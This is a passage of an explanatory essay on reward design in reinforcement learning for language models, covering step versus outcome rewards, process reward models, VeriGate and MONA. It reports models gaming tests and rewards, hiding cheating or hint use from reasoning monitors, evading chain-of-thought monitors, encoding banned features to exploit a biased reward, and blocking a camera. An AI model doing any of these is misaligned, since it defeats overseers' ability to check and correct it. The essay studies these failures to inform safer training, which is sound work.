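Two simple rewards show how a sum can become flat in this way. Suppose the agent's first action is to choose a direction, and x, between −1 and 1, measures how well that direction matches the hidden one. The reward for the first step is (1 + x)/4. The next state records the choice, and the reward for the second step is (1 − min(x, ½))/4.

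| Match, x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | **0.625** |

A learner that receives the first reward can work out x for every direction it tries. Without noise, 100 well-chosen directions are enough to calculate the hidden direction in 100 dimensions. A learner that receives only the total gets 0.5 every time until x exceeds 0.5, so until then it has no sign of whether it is getting closer. Fewer than one random direction in a million has an x above 0.5.

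These rewards add up, and each depends only on the current state and action, but coverage fails. Each direction leads to its own state, so no dataset of reasonable size can represent all the policies the learner might need to consider. This makes the coverability coefficient in Chen and colleagues' polynomial bound exponentially large, so the bound still holds but is useless. With step rewards, the learner doesn't need this coverage because the first reward has a simple structure, hidden by the sum, that lets it generalise from a few directions to all the others.

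Few real tasks have a second step that cancels the first so exactly. The result shows that simple rewards at each step don't guarantee efficient learning from their total, but it doesn't show how often this would be a problem in practice.

### Ratings on segments

Developers can split a trajectory into m equal segments and ask for a rating on each, a middle ground between one rating per trajectory and one per step. Someone judging a self-driving car might rate how it crosses an intersection, then how it parks. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of segment rating. In the first, the rater gives a thumbs up with probability σ(z), where z is the total reward in the segment. In the second, the learner receives z plus noise. In both cases, the learner aims to maximise the true total reward rather than the number of thumbs up.

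Let r_max be the largest reward that one step can give, in either direction. For yes-or-no ratings, the regret bound contains the factor

exp(H · r_max / 2m) · √m

Average regret per episode falls as 1/√K, so the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this factor. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.1:

| Segments, m | Largest reward per segment | exp(H · r_max / 2m) | √m | Factor | Relative number of episodes | Relative number of ratings |
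|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148.4 | 1 | 148 | 22,026 | 22,026 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.65 | 3.16 | **5.2** | **27** | **272** |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 10 | 10.5 | 111 | 11,052 |

The need for exponentially more data comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is nearly flat at high and low rewards. Du and colleagues prove that this need is unavoidable by constructing a problem in which the best action leads to a state that gives a reward of r_max at every step, and any other action leads to a state that gives slightly less. Suppose the rewards total 10 after the best action and 9 after another. A single rating of the whole episode is almost always a thumbs up, with a thumbs down about once in 22,000 episodes for the better action and once in 8,100 for the worse one. With separate ratings for ten equal segments, each segment gets a thumbs up 73.1 per cent of the time for the better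 action and 71.1 per cent for the worse one, a difference that takes far fewer episodes to detect.

The same effect makes large reward gaps hard to measure with comparisons. It depends on the rater applying the same curve to the total however long the segment is. If people judged a long drive by its average quality instead, the curve wouldn't flatten as the drive got longer.

The factor rises again from 5.2 to 10.5 because of the √m. In the same example, going from ten segments to 100 increases the difference between the two actions only from 0.20 to 0.25 thumbs up per episode, but it increases the standard deviation of the number of thumbs up from 1.4 to 5.0. A rating on one step is almost as random as a rating on ten, so summing more ratings adds noise much faster than information.

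The rise is therefore a real feature of this problem, and Du and colleagues' lower bound also contains √m once there are enough episodes. The factor is lowest when m = H · r_max, where the largest possible reward in a segment is 1. But 5.2 and 10.5 don't predict actual regret, because the upper bound contains other terms that depend on m and both bounds describe worst cases. In the paper's experiments, regret fell rapidly as m increased, but these experiments were poorly suited to detecting the rise because they used r_max = 0.5, for which the factor is lowest at 50 segments and only 10 per cent higher at 100.

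The rise also does not mean that labelling every step of a mathematical solution is wasteful, because people can see that "200 − 120 = 90" is wrong much more reliably than the raters in the example with 100 segments can judge a step. Those raters give the best possible step a thumbs up only 52.5 per cent of the time, so they are almost guessing.

When feedback is a noisy sum over each segment, the number of segments, m, hardly affects worst-case regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Du and colleagues' upper bound for S states and A actions is of order S · A · √(HK) and their lower bound is of order √(S · A · H · K), regardless of m. In their model, every step adds its own noise, so ten sums of ten steps together contain as much noise as one sum of 100 steps. Splitting the episode therefore doesn't make its total any easier to estimate.

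This is compatible with the earlier server example, even though separate results for 20 stages reduced the number of trajectories there from 8,000 to 400. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(S · A), which is about 6.3 for a chain of 20 states with two actions. A twentyfold saving in data corresponds to a factor of only √20, or about 4.5, in regret, which fits within that gap.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. For noisy sums, its upper and lower bounds match at order d · √(HK), again regardless of m. But in the paper's hard example, the reward at each step already combines all the unknown weights, so splitting the trajectory doesn't separate them. When each step depends on a different unknown, as in the server example,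 smaller segments can still save a lot of data.

For yes-or-no ratings, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the factor exp(H · r_max / 2m) · √m, but it requires r_max to be at least 0.5, which rules out the example in the table. They then let the learner choose where to divide each trajectory after seeing it. Their upper bound is lowest for segments of equal length, but a better analysis might find a benefit from unequal ones. People may also find it easier to rate a whole parking manoeuvre than half of one, and the model doesn't include this effect.

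### How the results fit together

None of these results contradicts the polynomial bounds, because each breaks a condition that those bounds need:

| Problem | Condition it breaks | What the data needed can grow exponentially with |
|---|---|---|
| Lock with feedback only at the end | Each reward depends only on the current state and action | Number of digits |
| All-success rule | The total is a sum of step rewards | Number of steps |
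| Two-step problem | Data can cover the policies under consideration | Number of features |
| Yes-or-no ratings of long segments | Ratings respond to differences in reward | Reward per segment |

If the state included all the digits entered so far, the lock would only move from the first row to the third, because covering every four-digit combination takes at least 10,000 trajectories.

The last row differs from the others because the polynomial bounds for comparisons already account for it through a factor that grows exponentially with the range of total rewards.

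The lower bounds also concern the hardest problems in a class. They show that no algorithm can guarantee success on every problem in the class from a reasonable amount of data, but a particular task may be much easier.

### Proofs, essays and software

A proof is the closest of the three to the all-success rule, since one false step can invalidate it. Ren and Xie make this comparison for methods that check mathematics step by step, and Kausik and colleagues describe their lock as a simplified version of writing a proof with feedback on its correctness. But a theorem usually has many proofs, unlike a lock, which has only one combination. Finding the first digit of a lock also doesn't help with the second, whereas a model that learns to subtract correctly can use that skill in thousands of problems.

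If a program checks only the final answer to a problem, the score doesn't follow the all-success rule either, because a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer by luck and score 1.

Kausik and colleagues also compare their lock to writing a structured essay with guidance. In most essays, though, one weak paragraph lowers the essay's value without reducing it to zero, so the value is closer to a sum of the paragraphs' values. A score for the finished essay may then be enough to learn from with a polynomial amount of data, but a thumbs up may not be if nearly every essay gets one. The essay becomes more like the lock if an early contradiction makes the reader distrust everything after it.

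For software, much depends on how developers calculate the reward. If a program earns 1 only when it passes every test, the reward follows the all-success rule. If it earns a point for each test it passes, the reward is closer to a sum, although one syntax error can still make it fail every test. A coding agent also gets something like clicks while it works, because error messages and test results often show where a problem is. But these signals cover only what the tools check. For example, the agent that sped up the shop's sales page got no warning that its code never deleted the stored results.

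The amount of data needed also depends on how often a mistake is fatal. Suppose the server follows the all-success rule, but a wrong choice at any stage breaks it only one time in ten. Random choices produce a working server 36 per cent of the time. The success rate is 37.7 per cent when a given choice is right and 34.0 per cent when it is wrong. About 2,600 pass-or-fail results are enough to identify the better option at about 98 per cent of stages. When every mistake is fatal, it takes more than a million random trajectories to produce about one success.

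### Starting from a model that often succeeds

In the hard all-success problems, successful trajectories are extremely rare in the data. Developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model that already does much better than chance. Suppose that every mistake is fatal again, and that the starting model makes the right choice at each of 20 stages with probability p:

| Chance of the right choice, p | Chance that all 20 are right | Average attempts per success | C_sa of the best policy |
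|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 87 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 8.2 | 1.11 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | **2.8** | 1.05 |

State-action coverage barely changes, but the average number of attempts per success falls from over a million to about three. For a single task with predictable actions, the agent needs to succeed only once, because it can then repeat what it did.

The same reasoning applies to whole texts, for which state-action coverage is no better than trajectory coverage. Suppose a model solves a problem in a share s of its attempts. A policy that produces only the model's successful answers, in the same proportions, makes each of them 1/s times as probable. Its trajectory coverage coefficient is therefore 1/s, however long the answers are. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, the coefficient is 4. Final scores can identify the successful answers, so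 the learner does not have to work out which steps made them succeed. However, if the final check accepts lucky solutions, the policy will reproduce those too.

A model's average success rate can hide problems that it never solves. If half its attempts succeed, it might solve every problem half the time, or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. In the second case, the final scores on any one problem give the model nothing to learn from, because every attempt gets the same score. Progress on the unsolved problems then depends on skills that carry over from problems where the scores vary.

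Step scores computed from rollouts don't solve this, because if every completion fails, every step gets a score of zero. A person or AI judge who can recognise a sound step without seeing a successful solution could still tell the model which attempts got furthest. Developers could also start the model from a partial solution, close enough to the end that it sometimes succeeds, and move the starting point back as the model improves.

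## Does rewarding steps make training safer and more reliable?

Step labels can reduce the data a learner needs, and they catch solutions that reach the right answer by luck, which a check of the final answer would accept. Some researchers also argue that training on steps makes AI systems safer.

### The case for process supervision

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, made this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). In what they call a process-based system, people understand how the task divides into steps and supervise those steps directly. In an outcome-based system, developers optimise the whole system for its final results. Process-based systems can work when nobody can measure the outcome in time, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. Supervising steps also gives a capable system less incentive to raise an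 outcome score in unintended ways. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted developers to choose early, because they expected outcome-based training to be hard to abandon once people relied on it.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), published when it released its 800,000 step labels. It said that outcome supervision may reward an unaligned process, while process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss known as the "alignment tax". In mathematics, OpenAI found that the tax was negative, because the reward model trained on steps also picked correct answers more often. OpenAI said that nobody knew how far this result would extend beyond mathematics.

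The experiment behind that post did not train a model on step scores or measure safety, so the alignment benefit was an argument rather than a finding. The argument needs four premises:

- Raters can tell whether a step is good.
- The steps they read are the ones that produce the answer.
- Step scores stay accurate when a model trains against them.
- Approved steps lead to acceptable results.

### Whether raters can judge a step

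People can judge "200 − 120 = 90" easily. They do much worse on harder material, where even the experts behind *ProcessBench* often disagreed.

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek's report on an open reasoning model, gives this difficulty as a reason for not using PRMs. The developers found it hard to define a step outside a few kinds of task. They also found it hard to decide whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels would not scale. Finally, they argued that a model trained against a PRM inevitably learns to exploit it, and that retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process.

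DeepSeek accepted that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation. Its R1-Zero model, rewarded by fixed rules for right answers and correct formatting, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. This shows that a model can learn to reason well without step rewards. It is weaker evidence of how badly step rewards fail, because DeepSeek published no results from its attempts with PRMs.

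Learned judges also get worse as problems get harder. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a PRM's scores with the correctness of final answers on three sets of problems. The scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500, a standard test set. The match was worse on olympiad problems, and many correct solutions received low scores on DAPO-MATH-17k, an even harder set.

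Stuhlmüller and Byun's approach suggests dividing the task until each step is small enough to judge. This works for errors within a single step, but less well for omissions. In the fix to the shop's sales page, no step deleted the stored results, so a rater who labels steps one by one may find none to mark as wrong. Finer division could make such an omission harder to notice, unless someone also judges the plan as a whole.

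### Whether the written steps produce the answer

A language model can write a sound explanation for an answer it reached in another way. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, gave plausible reasons for it, and almost never mentioned the pattern. Across the biases they tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

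Models that reason at length before answering are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but not reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favours option C. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in six environments where they could use a planted flaw to earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to use the flaw on over 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

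Step labels might not correct reasoning that omits the real basis for an answer. A rater who reads four reasonable lines in favour of option C may approve all four, even though a hint decided the answer. Rewarding those lines would make the model better at justifying C.

Even without planted hints, which are a severe test, models sometimes justify contradictory answers after the fact. For example, a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The measured rates range from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

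Task difficulty also matters, because written steps are better evidence of a model's real process when the model cannot do without them. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing any steps, so the steps it does write may have little to do with its choice. On a long calculation, it may need to write down intermediate results. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi summarises Google's safety report on that model as saying that Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but that doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks.

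For some purposes, it does not matter whether a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer. If every line of a proof is valid, the theorem is true however the model found it. Similarly, an agent's command to delete a file has the same effect whatever reasoning came before it. Whether the steps reflect the real process matters most when developers want to use approved reasoning as evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, a use implied by OpenAI's phrase "aligned chain-of-thought".

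### What happens when a model trains against step scores

Choosing the solution that a process reward model (PRM) scores highest out of 1,860 already somewhat favors solutions the PRM overrates. Reinforcement learning favors them much more, because each update makes the overrated solutions more common, and the model being trained then finds variations on them.

How easily a model can exploit the PRM depends partly on how developers combine the step scores. Suppose a PRM gives every plausible line 0.9 and the false line in the notebook solution 0.1. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the false line lowers it by 0.8, but one harmless extra line adds 0.9. If the reward is the lowest score, the false line reduces the whole solution's reward to 0.1, and extra lines cannot raise it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that training with the sum collapsed almost at once, while credit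 based on the minimum matched the results of training on final answers in about 30 per cent as many training steps. The paper's best model also used checked final answers for about a tenth of the training problems, which further reduced exploitation of the PRM.

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, relies more on the final check. It starts from GRPO, which provides no training signal when all the answers to a prompt get the same final score. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and writes eight answers, there is a 66 per cent chance that all eight fail. VeriGate uses step scores from a PRM only in that case. When some answers pass and others fail, it uses the final check alone.

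For a group that fails completely, each step receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that answer:

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

where r_j is the PRM's score for step j and S is the number of steps. VeriGate then subtracts the average c over all steps of all answers in the group and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the credit for every token in that step.

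The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. Averaging the six accuracies gives:

| Training signal | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of step scores, gated by the final check | 26.7% | not tested |
| VeriGate's step credit without the gate | 21.7% | not tested |
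| VeriGate | **27.8%** | **43.6%** |

Training the smaller model on step scores alone cut its accuracy by more than half. Most of the recovery came from adding the gate, which raised accuracy from 10.0 to 26.7 per cent with the same product of step scores. The step credit added about another percentage point.

VeriGate's gains are smaller than they first look. The paper reports improvements of about 20 and 12 per cent, but these are averages of the relative gain on each benchmark. The larger model's average includes a 50 per cent gain on AIME, where it solved three problems out of 30 instead of two. With the smaller model, Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses no step scores, averaged 26.6 per cent, 1.2 points behind VeriGate.

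The experiment gives clearer evidence of exploitation. On a set of hard problems, the researchers scored the trained models' answers with the PRM used in training and with another PRM, Math-Shepherd:

| Trained with | Score from the training PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | **0.508** | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | **0.142** | 1.6% |

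The model trained on the product learned to get high scores from one particular PRM. It wrote neatly numbered steps that restated the problem at length and still reached the wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues take VeriGate's higher score from Math-Shepherd as a sign of better reasoning. This is weaker evidence because both models got almost everything wrong, and PRMs trained on rollout labels, such as Math-Shepherd, do poorly on hard problems.

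The gate also leaves the PRM with a lot of influence. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of the MATH prompts and 82.9 per cent of the harder DAPO-MATH prompts. VeriGate would rely on the PRM for all of them, and the PRM's scores are least accurate on these problems.

The paper proves that VeriGate's credit stays the same when the same amount is added to every total c in a group, or when every c is multiplied by the same positive number. A model therefore gains nothing from a style that raises all these totals equally. The proof does not cover padding an answer with extra steps. Suppose a PRM gives 0.5 to every step of two failed answers, one with two steps and one with four. The opening step of the shorter answer has a total of 1 and gets a credit of −0.16, while the opening step of the longer answer has a total of 2 and gets +1.72, although the PRM rated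 every step the same.

These failures come from the learned scorer rather than from step feedback itself. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used artificial problems in which a program could check each step exactly. Rewarding the process on these problems reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more faithful to the correct solution. Few tasks outside mathematics and formal logic allow such a check.

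### Penalising what a model admits

Developers can also score a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. This looks like process supervision, but it creates a different incentive.

Suppose a coding agent can either try to solve a task honestly, which works 40 per cent of the time, or copy the expected output into the program, which always passes the tests. Passing earns 1 point. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and deducts λ points if the agent mentions the shortcut there.

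| Behaviour | Average reward | With λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 − λ | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | **1** |

The penalty makes honesty more rewarding than an open shortcut, but no value of λ makes it more rewarding than a silent one unless the developers can catch the shortcut in the code itself. If an inspection finds the shortcut with probability d, and the agent then loses the same λ, the silent shortcut earns 1 − λd on average. Honesty earns more than that once λd exceeds 0.6.

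*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports this effect in a coding agent. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95 per cent of its cheating on two common exploits, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions and outputs. When the researchers penalised the agent during training whenever the first monitor flagged cheating, the agent learned to cheat without writing down its intention. They advised developers not to train a model's reasoning to look good.

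Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. The figure doesn't measure how much the exposure changed the model.

A model's reasoning may stop revealing cheating even when only its final output is penalised. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating, but only in its final output. The model then left it out of its reasoning as well. They suspect the same would happen in more realistic training, where developers often penalise bad outputs.

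Rewarding correct steps differs from penalising admissions of cheating because the label depends on whether the step is correct. A model that leaves out the incorrect step "200 − 120 = 90" still needs to know how many notebooks remain, so the surest way to a better score is to subtract correctly. An admission of cheating is true and useful to the developers, and penalising it removes that information without stopping the cheating.

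The distinction is less clear in practice. A PRM teaches the model to hide its doubts if it scores "80 notebooks are left" above "I think 80 notebooks are left, but I haven't checked", and to hide corrections if it marks down every solution with a corrected mistake. Developers can reduce this risk by scoring only the steps of the solution they show to users, not the model's private reasoning. The research note suggests that some of the pressure would still carry over to that reasoning.

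Rewarding admissions can also go wrong. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model learned that caveats raised its score, so it added many of them. It also wrote comments to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

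### What developers disclose about their rewards

Leading developers describe some of the behaviour they reward, but usually say little about where in a trajectory they apply the reward. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges the severity of undesirable behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, and the company lowers the reward of trajectories that contain it. The penalty applies to the whole trajectory, so an agent that lies in one step out of 50 gets a lower reward for all 50. xAI applies it in environments designed to provoke the behaviour and in more general ones.

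Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions new reinforcement learning techniques that can use more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". This describes the training data but doesn't specify whether Google rewards each step or only the final result. In a passage from its Argon report quoted by thezvi, Google says it does not train directly against its reasoning monitors or use their outputs as a training signal, so that the monitors stay useful.

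NVIDIA's technical reports describe an all-or-nothing reward for competitive programming, which depends on a sound check. Xataka reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 because it was creating environments faster than it could review them. More than 10 per cent had some problem, and human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms. A gate like VeriGate's would not catch such errors, because it relies on the final check whenever that check distinguishes between answers.

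### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Even if raters approve every step, the result may be bad. A rater may fail to foresee a consequence, as the reviewer of the shop's code did, or training may teach the system to combine steps that look harmless into a plan that nobody would have approved.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address the harmful plans in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for an action at step t includes the rewards that follow it:

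r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Under MONA, the credit is

r_t + approval(s_t, a_t)

The approval is an overseer's judgement, made at the time of the action, of how useful that action will be later. Although the optimisation is short-sighted, the system can still learn to prepare for the future, as long as the overseer can see why the preparation makes sense.

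Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes those tests. The program passes strict tests 60 per cent of the time and always passes trivial ones. An overseer slightly prefers the strict tests.

| Tests the agent writes | Overseer's approval | Average later reward | Credit in ordinary training, with approval added | Credit under MONA |
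|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **0.6** |
| Trivial | 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.4** | 0.4 |

Ordinary training and MONA use the same approval. In ordinary training, the later reward outweighs the approval, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing at the first step by making the second step easier.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a task of the same form, in which a language model wrote tests and then code. Unlike MONA, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and its reward rose while the code got no better by the true standard.

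In a second task, a language model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it. The developers did not want nationality to affect the decision, but the reward favoured decisions that depended on it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary, where an overseer was unlikely to notice it. MONA gave the summary step no credit for helping the decision step exploit the biased reward, and the model did not learn to encode nationality.

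In the third task, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. The developers wanted it to push in only one, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent earned more reward for extra boxes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in the others. MONA's agent pushed in one box as intended, because the overseer saw no value in blocking the camera.

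The overseer did not have to recognise the harmful plan in any of these tasks, only to avoid rewarding its first part. This protects better than detecting bad behaviour, which gets harder as systems become more capable. But the tasks were small, two of them had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to contain such a tempting plan.

### Step scores that pass results back

MONA separates when feedback arrives from what it is based on, which the term "process supervision" often combines. Feedback can arrive at every step and still be based on results, as Math-Shepherd's labels are. In the test-writing example, such labels would give a trivial set of tests the highest possible score, because it leads to success every time. VeriGate's step credit also includes the scores of later steps, so an early step can gain credit by raising the PRM's scores for later steps without necessarily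 improving them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun's safety argument therefore applies to a method that uses a PRM only if the step score reflects a judgement of the step and the training algorithm does not add later rewards to that score. Step scores computed from outcomes may help a model learn faster, but the model still has an incentive to raise the outcome score by any available route.

MONA depends on the overseer's judgement of a single step. A shopping chatbot can make a false claim about a television in one reply, and an overseer who believes the claim will approve the reply. Longer steps make this worse, because a whole harmful plan may fit inside one. If a step is an hour of work by a coding agent, the agent could write trivial tests and pass them before anyone judges its work.

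### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA does not learn plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. For example, an agent might discover that an odd-looking change to a database makes a program ten times faster an hour later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the change because the program sped up. Under MONA, the agent keeps making the change only if the overseer can be persuaded in advance that it is worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this will sometimes lower performance.

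The loss depends on how accurately the overseer foresees the results of an action. Suppose the approval, together with any immediate reward, is always within ε of the best total reward still achievable after an action. An agent that picks the highest-rated action can lose at most 2ε at each step, because the overseer might overrate the chosen action by ε and underrate the best one by ε. Over H steps the loss is at most 2εH. With ε = 0.01 on a scale where the highest total is 1, this bound is 0.4 for 20 steps. For 64 steps it is 1.28, which is more than the highest total and so guarantees nothing. An overseer whose errors are rare or mostly harmless would do much better than this worst case.

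Unlike training on hindsight, MONA does not adjust the reward for a step based on what happens later. If the shop's developers lower the agent's reward after the server crashes, the agent can learn to delete stored results even though the reviewer never thought of it. But training on later outcomes would also reward the agent for hiding the crash if that led to a better final rating. Under MONA, the agent learns neither behavior from the outcome.

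Developers could instead use the crash to improve the overseer, for example by adding "When does the program delete its stored results?" to its instructions. The agent would then learn from the overseer's better foresight. This is slower than training on the result directly, but a person can read the new instruction and decide whether it makes sense. If developers automate the process and fit the overseer's approval to whatever earns a high final score, later rewards reach the agent again through the overseer, and MONA's protection is lost.
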